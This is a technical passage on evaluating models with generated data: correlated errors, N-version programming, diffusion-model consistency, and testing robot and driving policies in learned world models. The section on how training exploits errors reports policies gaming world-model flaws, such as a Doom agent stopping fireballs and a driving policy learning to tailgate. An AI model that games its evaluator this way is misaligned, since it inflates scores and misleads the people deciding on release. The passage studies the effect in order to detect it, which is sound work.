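A tester who can run two models can look for a hidden relationship between them by counting how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for many pairs of language models. Two Llama models, one based on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of such cases. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, although nobody had publicly stated any direct relationship between them.

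The method suits labelling models and judges, whose outputs are easy to compare. High agreement on errors doesn't prove that two models are related, because almost all models make some of the same mistakes, and the study found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. The tester therefore needs a baseline from models of similar accuracy that are known to be unrelated. Low agreement is reassuring only for the kinds of case in the sample.

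Generators are harder to compare, since their videos of the same scene match exactly only if the weights, settings and random seed are the same. A tester can instead prompt both generators for the same 50 hazard types and have people record which ones each gets wrong, and how. If both show wheelchairs sliding sideways, the test generator won't expose that error in a policy trained on the other generator's video, even if the supplier says the two generators have separate origins.

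### Why independent development isn't enough

Buying test data from a second supplier removes the first link in the table and perhaps several others. The benefit depends on whether the two generators fail on different things. Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer uses the majority result. The method would be extremely reliable if the programs failed independently.

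Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally won't. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for the same task, and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them that fail on input $x$. Choose an input $X$ at random, as it would occur in use. A randomly chosen program fails with probability

$$\mu = E[\theta(X)].$$

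Now choose two programs separately. On any given input $x$ they both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because neither team influenced the other. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \mu^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only $\mu^2$. The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise, if one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated.

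The same formula applies to generators if $x$ is a hazard type and failure means drawing it wrongly. Suppose that a generator has a 5% chance of misdrawing each of the easier 90% of hazard types, and a 55% chance of misdrawing each of the other 10%. The average is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 10\%$. Two independently developed generators would both misdraw

$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2 = 3.25\%$$

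of types, against the 1% that independence predicts. The other 2.25 points are the variance. About 93% of the joint failures involve the harder types, so a hazard that everyone finds difficult to generate is the one for which a second generator offers the least protection. All of three such generators would misdraw about 1.7% of types, against 0.1% under independence.

With one generator for both training and testing, all of the 10% of types that it misdraws are potential shared blind spots. In this example, a second generator still cuts that share by about two thirds. The benefit may be larger, because Eckhardt and Lee's formula counts every joint failure, even when the two generators draw the same thing wrongly in different ways. For example, a policy trained on wheelchairs that move too slowly may fail a test with wheelchairs that move too fast, and an engineer would then investigate.

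The benefit may also be smaller, because the formula assumes the two generators were developed separately. If they share weights, logs or labels, their joint failure rate can rise as high as 10%, the rate for two copies of one model.

A generator built by a different method can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that different inputs are hard for each. A covariance, which can be negative, then replaces the variance. In the example, if the second generator had the same error rates but its hard 10% of types didn't overlap with the first one's, only 0.75% of types would be misdrawn by both, fewer than under independence. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case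 once methods may differ.

For driving tests, a hand-built simulator or a reconstruction of real drives may complement a learned video generator better than a second learned generator. In a hand-built simulator, a simulated wheelchair has the right geometry if the artist modelled it correctly, even if wheelchairs rarely appear in driving logs. The simulator will have other faults, such as unconvincing light or traffic. It may still share weaknesses with the generator, because a hazard that nobody thought to include will be missing from both.

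### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption directly. In their experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct answers, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program.

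Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when roughly 130 would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, although their individual rates imply about two joint failures. The statistical test rejected independence ($z = 100.51$, against a threshold of 2.33).

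About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical methods and geometry. They found no flaw in the specification that would explain the mistakes.

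Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the development process was too casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that students weren't representative programmers, and that the program was too small. They also said that two programs giving different wrong answers shouldn't count as a joint failure, because a vote could detect the disagreement.

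Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on average only 0.07% of the time, lower than the rates reported in the critics' own experiments. The 200 tests were only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own programs. The critics had also used students, and a participant with over ten years' professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none. Voting on each output value separately gave the same results as before. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities also found that failures weren't independent.

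The objection that the programs were too small is harder to dismiss. They averaged 554 lines, and Knight and Leveson replied mainly that their critics' programs were small too. They limited their conclusion to the one application. They concluded that calculations that assume independence overstate reliability, but didn't claim that multiple versions are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the same specification to five coding agents, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using agents from different suppliers gave limited protection. Among pairs of imperfect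 programs written by different agents, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Redundancy still improved the results. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million, while groups of three that voted failed 131 times. One bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. A second generator may help in the same way, by exposing errors peculiar to one bad model more reliably than errors that most models make.

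### How similar separately trained generators are

Many image and video generators are diffusion models. They learn to remove noise from images, and generate new images by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of these models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then started both models in each pair from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the models reproduced their own training photographs. With 100,000 each, they produced nearly identical new faces that no longer resembled photographs in either training set.

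The agreement between the two models means that they learned general features of faces, which is good for image generation. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to get an independent test generator by splitting a fleet's logs in half. Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish variance, which is how much a model depends on its particular training sample, from bias, which is the error that remains whichever sample is used. The agreement shows that the variance is small, but it doesn't measure the bias that the two models share.

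Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that even networks of different designs, a convolutional network and a transformer, made similar images from the same noise after training on separate sets of 30,000 faces. The average training image and the way pixels vary together predicted much of the result. When the researchers split the photographs so that these statistics differed between the sets, the models' outputs became much less alike. A test generator trained on another fleet's footage, from other cities and cameras, should therefore be more independent than one trained on the other half of the same logs.

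Under their theory, both halves would also share an error. When training data is limited, the simplified linear models they analyse treat subtle variation as noise and pull their images towards the average. They observed the same tendency in the full networks. Two generators trained on equally few images of an unusual vehicle might therefore both make it look too ordinary.

Other experiments found more differences. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that models trained on separate sets of photographs still diverge in fine detail, but much less with 10,000 or more images than with 1,000 or fewer. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of one network on the same 1,000 faces. Adding a single pooling layer, which widens the area of the image the network processes at once, made it copy its training images,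 and removing one badly distorted the faces. Design matters a great deal when data are scarce, as they are for rare hazards. Two generators with different designs may then fail differently, which would make a cross-check more useful, though both may be inaccurate.

Similar images from the same noise are also narrow evidence. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) examined a common method that adds fresh random noise at every step. Two models trained on 500 images each made similar pictures when they received the same sequence of added noise, but not when the sequences differed. Comparing pictures pair by pair also doesn't measure how often each generator produces a hazard or whether it draws the hazard correctly, and a test of policies depends on both.

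All of these experiments used small still images, mostly of faces, so they can't establish how alike two driving generators are. The evidence from driving is mixed. The world models in *DriveOddsBench* erred in opposite directions on the gap to the car ahead, a difference that testing across models would expose. But all eleven models missed real outcomes too often, and switching between them would not remove that error.

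### Training on one generator and testing on another

Van Breugel and colleagues measured the benefit of a cross-generator test on tabular data. The networks' mean AUC was 0.724 on records from the other 19 generators and 0.738 on real records. The cross-generator test therefore underestimated AUC by an average of 0.014, whereas testing on data from the same generator had overestimated it by an average of 0.103.

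The accuracy of the cross-generator score varied by dataset. For Circles, the same-generator score was 0.311 too high, while the cross-generator score was within 0.002 of the real one. For SEER, the prostate cancer records, the cross-generator score was still 0.058 too high. For the Covid-19 records it was 0.097 too low, further from the real score than the same-generator score was. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute the general underestimate to differences in how the generators assign labels. Pooling the generators' records blurs the boundary between positive and negative cases, which makes the test harder than one on real data.

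The method was better at choosing between models. On SEER, the cross-generator test ranked seven types of model in the same order as the real test, even with only five generators.

All 20 generators had the same design and learned from the same real records. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the generators shared this data and that the whole class of generator may make systematic errors. Their test could remove the accidental errors of one training run, but a patient group missing from the real records would be missing from every generated set too. A driving team that retrained its generator five times would get the same limited protection and spend much more money.

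### A table of training and test sources

A cross-generator test is more informative when it includes real data and a system trained on independent recordings. The tester lists the training sources as rows and the test sources as columns in a table, trains the same model design on each training source, and runs every model on every test. The training sets should be the same size and define each object the same way, and the tester should repeat the training with several random seeds. At least one column must contain real data, with labels from people or from a labeller that supplied none of the training labels.

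In a small example from *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the same vehicle detector, YOLOv5s, on each of three datasets, using about 7,400 training images. KITTI and BDD100K are real driving datasets. Virtual KITTI comes from a game engine rather than a learned generator, but its builders reconstructed it from five KITTI recordings, so it illustrates a link through shared driving logs. The figures are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

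| Trained on | Tested on BDD100K (real) | Tested on KITTI (real) | Tested on Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | 0.365 | 0.618 | 0.936 |
| KITTI | 0.256 | 0.985 | 0.759 |
| BDD100K | 0.712 | 0.642 | 0.885 |

In the top row, the inflation for a detector trained on Virtual KITTI is 0.318 when KITTI is the real test and 0.571 when BDD100K is. The detector looks better on KITTI, whose recordings were the source of the virtual scenes. A tester who had only the KITTI result would greatly overestimate how well the detector works elsewhere.

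The detector trained on BDD100K (bottom row) also scores 0.173 higher on Virtual KITTI than on BDD100K, so the virtual images are easier. This explains part of the 0.571 gap and leaves 0.398. On virtual images, the detector trained on Virtual KITTI scores only 0.051 higher than the one trained on BDD100K, but on BDD100K it scores 0.347 lower. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from its poor performance on those real images, and only a little from familiarity with the virtual ones.

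Real data can mislead in the same way. The detector trained on KITTI scores 0.985 on KITTI and 0.256 on BDD100K. Real test data should come from different roads, cameras and recording campaigns than the training data, and ideally from the place where the system will operate.

Adding a second generator as both a row and a column helps locate an error. The wheelchair detector from the worked example finds 95% of wheelchair users at dusk in its own generator's images and 40% on real streets. If it also finds about 40% in the second generator's images, the first generator probably has a peculiar way of drawing wheelchairs. If it finds 92%, the two generators probably draw them alike, and the cross-generator test has missed the problem. In either case, only the real column shows which generated score is closer to the truth. The tester needs a separate table for each important slice, because a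 good average can hide this pattern.

If retraining a large driving policy for every row is too expensive, a developer can still fill in a single row by testing one fixed set of weights on many benchmarks. KE:SAI tested its policy this way on six driving benchmarks and reports that it performed about as well on each as the best published policies trained under the same conditions. Using the same weights throughout prevents a developer from tuning a separate version to the quirks of each benchmark.

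The six columns differ in how independent they are of the training data. The 7 hours of AlpaSim training scenes are less than 0.5% of the total, but they come from the same reconstruction software as AlpaSim's test scenes, so an auditor should mark that column as linked. An outside auditor can't mark the row for Alpamayo 1, because its training data haven't been disclosed.

Good results on all six benchmarks could also reflect a shortcut that works in all of them. KE:SAI's policy can receive target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on its route. KE:SAI warns that policies tend to steer towards such points even when one lies off the road, so it withheld all three from about 75% of the examples in the last stage of training. A tester can check for this shortcut by moving a point off the road and seeing whether the policy steers towards it.

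## Testing a policy inside a learned world model

The detectors in a table of training and test sources all face the same images, but in a closed-loop test a policy's actions determine which frames the world model generates next. Two policies that start from the same photograph can therefore be in quite different scenes a few seconds later. If one of them trained in that world model, it may have learned to bring about scenes where the model's errors favour the policy.

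### One run, step by step

Suppose a robot arm has to put a towel in a basket. The tester gives the policy a real photograph of the table, and the policy returns an action, usually a short series of arm movements. The world model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy responds to the last frame with its next action. This repeats until time runs out. A judge then scores the generated video 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy's generated-test score is the share of successes over many starting photographs.

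Only the first photograph is real, and the policy and the judge see only generated frames after that. If the gripper misses the towel but the world model shows it lifting the towel anyway, the policy will carry on to the basket and the judge will pass the run. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, using a method now called WorldGym with GPT-4o as the judge. The generated robot arms usually moved as commanded, but the objects were less reliable: some changed into different objects, and an orange disappeared.

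The judge can be wrong even about real video. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) checked their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 real robot episodes that people had already labelled. It passed all 24 successes, but also 6 of the 24 failures. If it passes every success and a quarter of all failures, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time will score 40%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time will score 70%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 30. With only 24 failures in the check, the true share of failures it passes could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. A judge that shares its origin with the policy may add other errors.

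### How errors build up during a run

Developers usually train a world model to continue recorded video, so the frames it receives as history are always real. During a test, it receives its own output instead. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting errors in Ctrl-World, a robot world model that takes six recent frames and generates the next five for three cameras at once. A small error in the first five frames becomes part of the history for the next five, which come out slightly worse. As this repeats, a bowl can turn into a shapeless blob within seconds.

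Even rare errors matter in a long simulated run. Some robot tasks need 40 or more successive predictions. If each had a 1% chance of an error serious enough to change the outcome, and the errors were independent, a run of 40 would have a 33% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.99^{40}$). In practice the risk per prediction probably rises during the run, because after the first error the model predicts from a scene unlike anything in its training data.

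In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the decline over 40 seconds with the Fréchet video distance. This metric compares statistical features of generated and real video, and lower values mean better video. For Wan 2.1, a general video model that they adapted to robots, the distance rose from 197 in the first eight seconds to 321 in the last eight. Adding a memory that always keeps the first frame and a selection of earlier ones reduced the distance to 35 in the first eight seconds, but it still nearly tripled to 98 in the last eight.

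As a different remedy, Bardhan and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on its own output. At each training step, the model first generates up to nine clips in a row, so that its history contains its own mistakes. It then produces 16 alternative continuations, and training favours those closest to the real recording. In a blind comparison, people preferred the resulting videos 80% of the time. Both remedies make long runs look more realistic, which should help a test, but neither result measures how often the judge's verdict matches what a real robot would have done.

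### How training exploits the errors

Let $V(\pi)$ be the real success rate of policy $\pi$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ its success rate inside the world model. Then

$$\hat V(\pi) = V(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the world model's error for that policy, or in other words the inflation. Training inside the model looks for a policy with a high $\hat V$. It can find one by making the policy better, or by finding behaviour for which $e$ is large, and the training signal is the same in both cases.

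The effect appears even if a developer only picks the best of several finished policies. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the world model's errors shift their scores at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer will on average look about 25 points better than it is. With four policies, it will look about 10 points better. Testing on more scenes doesn't reduce this gap, because $e(\pi)$ isn't sampling noise. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, may try millions of small variations and keep whatever raises the score.

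Ha and Schmidhuber demonstrated this in *World Models* (2018), using a task from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained a small world model on them, and then trained a policy entirely inside that model. In some versions of the model, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from ever producing a fireball, which is not possible in the real game.

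Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called temperature to control how random the world model's predictions were. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in both the model and the game.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

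Moving at random averaged 210 in the actual game, so the policy with the nearly perfect score inside the model was no better than random. A developer who chose by that score would have picked the worst of the five policies. Adding randomness to the model made the loophole unreliable, so the policy had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, it scored higher in the game than in the model, so the inflation was negative even though the policy was trained and tested in the same model. More randomness than that made the task so hard that the policy learned less.

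The same thing could happen in driving. If a policy trains in a world model where other cars brake hard too rarely, as in Liu and colleagues' example, it can learn to follow them closely, because it arrives sooner and never hits anything in the model. The habit would also appear safe when tested in the same model.

The shares $g_k$ of the slices in the formula for measured error then depend on the policy. Training raises the share of situations in which the model is too lenient, which doesn't happen with a fixed set of test images. Ordinary traffic statistics can't correct the shares, because they don't show how often this particular policy would get into each situation on real roads.

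Researchers have several ways to limit exploitation. Wang and colleagues list short generated runs, which leave less time for errors to grow, and training objectives designed to underrate outcomes the recorded data don't support. Researchers can also train several world models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, though this can't detect an error that all the models share.

In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) improved a robot policy by training it on output from their world model, WEAVER. WEAVER generated the outcomes of several possible action sequences from the same starting point. They kept the best sequence only if its predicted gain exceeded a threshold, and trained the policy on the resulting segments of 36 steps, or about 2.4 seconds. On a physical robot arm, average success over five tasks rose by 38%, which was within 4% of the gain from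 the same number of real segments. Training on both real and generated segments did better than training on either alone. The method still needed real data, because WEAVER itself had learned from 250 real runs of these tasks. A policy that had merely exploited WEAVER's errors would have shown little or no gain on the real robot.

### Correlation and rank violation

Studies of world-model testing usually run several policies both in the model and in a reference environment, then report how well the two sets of scores agree. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. If $x_i$ is the score of policy $i$ in the world model, $y_i$ its score in the reference, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

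$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. For Ha and Schmidhuber's five policies, it is −0.91.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how costly the mistakes in a ranking are. For each policy $i$, the tester looks for other policies $j$ that the world model puts on the wrong side of it, and records the largest real difference among them:

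$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |y_i - y_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i < x_j) \neq (y_i < y_j)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the order of the two policies differs between the two environments and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 60%, 50% and 40% and world-model scores of 70%, 80% and 60%. The first two are swapped in the world model, and their real success rates differ by 10 points, so the violations are 10, 10 and 0 and the MMRV is 6.7 points. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good adds little to the MMRV, which is sensible because choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

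Neither measure shows whether the scores are accurate. If three policies score 90%, 80% and 70% in the world model and 60%, 50% and 40% in reality, the correlation is a perfect 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet every score is 30 points too high. A company that required 70% for release would approve all three, though none would meet that standard in reality. Evaluators should therefore report the average difference between the two scores alongside any correlation.

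Correlations from a handful of policies are very uncertain. The usual approximate interval comes from Fisher's transformation, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$. For $r = 0.9$ and five policies, $z$ is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.71, so the 95% interval for $r$ is 0.09 to 0.99. With eight policies it is 0.53 to 0.98, and with 20 it is 0.76 to 0.96. The formula treats the policies as a random sample, which they rarely are. A researcher can raise the correlation by including one very bad policy that any world model would rank last.

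### Comparisons with another simulator

Quevedo and colleagues used the simulator LIBERO as their reference, so their results measure how well one simulator imitates another. They tested OpenVLA, a general robot policy, on four groups of tasks with 32 runs each. Its success rate was lower in the world model than in LIBERO on all four. On the easiest group it was 69% in the world model and 91% in LIBERO, and on the hardest it was 16% and 47%. The order of difficulty was the same in both simulators.

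Quevedo and colleagues then made OpenVLA worse by adding random noise to its actions. The world model now gave scores that were far too high. With the least noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 9% of runs in LIBERO and 50% in the world model. With more noise the figures were 6% and 28%, and with the most noise 0% and 12%. The researchers suggest that the model is more likely to generate a false success when given unfamiliar actions. They had trained it partly on recordings of OpenVLA in LIBERO, so the original policy's movements were familiar, unlike the noisy ones.

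The paper concludes that the world model preserves the ranking of policies, and it did put the three noisy versions in the right order. But it gave the original policy an average of about 42% over the four groups, below the 50% for the version with the least noise. In LIBERO, the original was ahead by 67% to 9%. The noisy version's 50% is uncertain by about 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the lead of nearly 60 points in LIBERO did not appear in the world model. Anyone who tests a new policy in a world model built from an old policy's runs could have the same problem.

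In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared policy scores from two world models with scores from the simulator RoboTwin. They trained five versions of the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100% of a dataset, and ran each one in Ctrl-World and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Ctrl-World's scores correlated strongly with RoboTwin's, and Cosmos-Predict's correlated less strongly. Both world models gave consistently higher success rates than the simulator, which Shang and colleagues attribute to partial overfitting to successful examples. The policies hadn't trained inside either world model, but they had learned from the same dataset as the world models.

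The world models Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict were about equally good at producing video with the same general features as the originals. They differed more in how closely the robot arm followed the right path. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ctrl-World scored 0.48 and Cosmos-Predict 0.29. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a test of actions depends on where the arm goes.

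The robot world model *RoboScape* (2025) reached a Pearson correlation of 0.953, again measured against a simulator. This is useful evidence that a world model can learn the rules of an environment from video. But simulated physics is simpler and more regular than real physics, so the correlation with real robots could be much lower.

### Comparisons with real robots

Jain and colleagues compared WEAVER with a physical robot arm on five tasks, including stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans, with 20 real trials per task. They used two policies, the original $\pi_{0.5}$ and a version with further training. They recorded the actions from each real trial, replayed them in WEAVER, and had people judge the generated video. Because the test was open-loop, the policy couldn't react to WEAVER's mistakes. Every generated run also needed a real one first, so the experiment validates the world model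 but doesn't save any real trials.

| World model | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Typical error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.552 | 0.215 | 41 points |
| WEAVER before training on these tasks | 0.563 | 0.155 | 36 points |
| WEAVER after training on these tasks | 0.863 | 0.035 | 19 points |

The last row is a good result, and it took only 50 real runs per task. But 19 points is almost four trials in 20, which would be too much for a release decision. The 250 runs also came from the original $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same robot, so WEAVER had learned how this policy tends to succeed and fail at these tasks. For tasks without such recordings, the second row is a better guide. Jain and colleagues don't specify the second policy's training data, which may have included WEAVER's own output.

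In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to follow robot actions. They compared its predictions with over 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks for a two-armed robot. They also edited the starting images to add new objects, backgrounds and distractions. They report that the system predicted which policies would do better, in both familiar and altered scenes, and which kinds of change would hurt performance most. It also exposed unsafe behaviour that would have been risky to provoke on a real robot. However, eight versions are a small sample for a correlation, and all came from one developer.

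Ma and colleagues graded the world models themselves. They collected 2,989 trajectories from real robots on eight tasks, about half from people operating the robots remotely and half from policies trained on real-robot data. Over 100 teams entered world models in a public challenge, and Ma and colleagues assembled 324,000 generated segments from these entries into full closed-loop runs of 20 to 30 segments each. Three people rated each run from 0 to 3. A run got 2 or 3 if it ended in the same success or failure as the real one, and 0 or 1 if it didn't. The higher score in each pair was for runs with realistic video.

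Among the automatic video measures, whether objects kept their appearance best predicted these ratings, with a correlation of 0.88. Background stability correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.45), because a model that ignores the robot's actions and produces a still image has a perfectly stable background. These correlations compare ways of grading world models, so they don't show how closely policy scores from a world model match real ones. They also favour measures of visual quality, since the ratings reward realistic video.

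Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to do the rating and tested it on more than 5,000 videos. It gave the same mark as people 87.8% of the time and came within one mark 99.2% of the time. The second figure overstates the agreement, because marks of 1 and 2 count as within one mark even though only one of them means the world model got the outcome right.

The final world model, GigaWorld-1, was also trained on some of the videos that the challenge entrants generated. Filtering removed low-quality videos, but realistic-looking errors could have passed from the entrants' world models to GigaWorld-1.

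The table summarises the studies that compared policy scores directly, including Scardecchia and Yang's, whose results follow.

| Study | Policies | Reference | What policy and world model have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | OpenVLA and three noisy versions | LIBERO simulator | World model learned partly from OpenVLA's runs |
| Shang and colleagues | Five versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ | RoboTwin simulator | Same training dataset |
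| Jain and colleagues | Two versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ | Real robot, 20 trials per task | World model learned from $\pi_{0.5}$'s runs |
| Gemini Robotics team | Eight versions of one policy | Real robot, over 1,600 trials | Same developer |
| Scardecchia and Yang | OpenVLA, Octo, RT-1-X | Published results from a real robot | Robot recordings from the Bridge dataset |

None of these studies tested a policy known to have trained inside the world model that scored it. Their correlations therefore apply to the safer case, in which the policy had no opportunity to learn the model's errors. A developer who trains and tests a policy in the same world model can't cite these correlations as evidence that the model's scores are accurate.

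### A ranking that depended on the number of sampling steps

Scardecchia and Yang tested three published policies on 17 tasks, with 10 starting frames per task and three runs from each frame. Their world models are diffusion models, which remove the noise from each frame over a series of sampling steps. Fewer steps take less computation, so a tester who has to generate thousands of runs has good reason to use as few as possible.

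The policies, tasks and judge were the same for every world model. With ten steps, the standard world model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the real success rates across all 51 combinations of policy and task. With two steps, the correlation fell to 0.21. The two-step model also ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA had done better on the real robot. Two other world models whose image compression had been trained only to reproduce images accurately also reversed the ranking.

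Two other models kept the right order with two steps, and their correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. Scardecchia and Yang had also trained the image compression in these models to make the next frame easy to predict, either directly or by having it identify the action that connected two frames. Each result comes from a single trained copy of the world model, but the pattern was the same after twice as much training, when the correlation for a standard model fell from 0.61 to 0.20.

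A tester who examined one policy at a time would have missed the problem. For each policy separately, the correlation across the 17 tasks changed by at most 0.14 in the three standard models. These models still predicted which tasks a given policy would do badly on about as well as before, but they had become much worse at comparing policies. A pooled correlation mixes these two abilities, so a study meant to show that a world model can rank policies should report the comparison between policies separately. With only three policies, a random guess at the ranking would be right one time in six.

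The test record should therefore include settings such as the number of sampling steps, along with the checkpoint. A tester can repeat part of the test with more steps to see whether the policies' ranking holds. If it doesn't, the difference between the policies comes at least partly from the world model.

### Driving policies

The evidence for driving is more limited, and much of it compares one simulator with another. The benchmark NAVSIM (2024) gives a policy real sensor data, takes its planned path, and moves the car along that path for four seconds in a simplified map of the traffic. The policy gets no new images during that time, and the other road users don't react to the car. This avoids errors in generated video, but it can't test whether the policy would recover from its own mistakes.

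*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends NAVSIM with a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. Before the test, software reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders it from positions that a car might reach a few seconds later. The policy plans from the original recording and from these rendered images, and the images closest to where its first plan would have taken it count most towards its score. The resulting scores had an $R^2$ of 0.8 with scores from a closed-loop simulator, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method. Every policy is tested on the same rendered images, so a policy can't steer the test towards the renderer's weaknesses as freely as it could in a world model.

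Neither result compares scores with real drives. Collisions are too rare for a driving team to count the way robot researchers count failed trials, but the team could compare more frequent events, such as hard braking or safety-driver interventions.

### World models that are too strict

A learned world model can also underestimate a policy. OpenVLA scored 16 to 31 points lower in Quevedo and colleagues' model than in LIBERO. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World and the first version of WEAVER also tended to underestimate policies, especially on bean pouring, which rarely appears in the world models' training data.

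One likely reason for the low scores in robot studies is that a manipulation task succeeds only if every stage works. The gripper has to reach the towel, hold it, carry it and release it in the right place, so a random error in the video is more likely to ruin a success than to create one. Driving may be different, because a drive usually counts as successful if no collision occurs, and a world model that drops a pedestrian from the scene also removes any collision with them. If so, the robot results are no reason to expect low scores in driving tests.

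A score that is too low can still be useful. If earlier comparisons show that a world model consistently underestimates policies of a certain kind, a high score for another such policy is good evidence that it performs well. The comparisons have to cover the right kind of policy, as Quevedo and colleagues' noisy policies show, because the same world model scored familiar behaviour too low and unfamiliar behaviour too high. Training a policy inside the model can make its behaviour unfamiliar, because the policy may discover behaviour that no real recording contains. Evaluators can use a modest number of paired real runs to estimate the offset and correct for it.

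World-model tests also save a great deal of work. Ma and colleagues cite 100 hours of human labour for 2,500 real trials of OpenVLA. WEAVER generates ten seconds of video in just under five seconds on one graphics processor, so a 40-second trial takes about 19 seconds and nobody has to reset the scene by hand. The tester can give two policies identical starting images, or change one object and nothing else. In an early choice between many versions of a policy, a world model with a correlation of 0.86 could remove most of the weak candidates before any reaches a robot.

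### Does the world model respond to actions?

If the actions a world model receives don't affect its output, every policy will get much the same score. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the generated arm followed the real one when they supplied the actions in different ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that received no actions scored 0.158. Supplying the actions through cross-attention, a standard way of feeding extra information into a network, raised the score only to 0.162, although that model would count as action-conditioned in any specification. Drawing the planned arm position as an image and adding it to the model's input at the matching place raised the score to 0.353.

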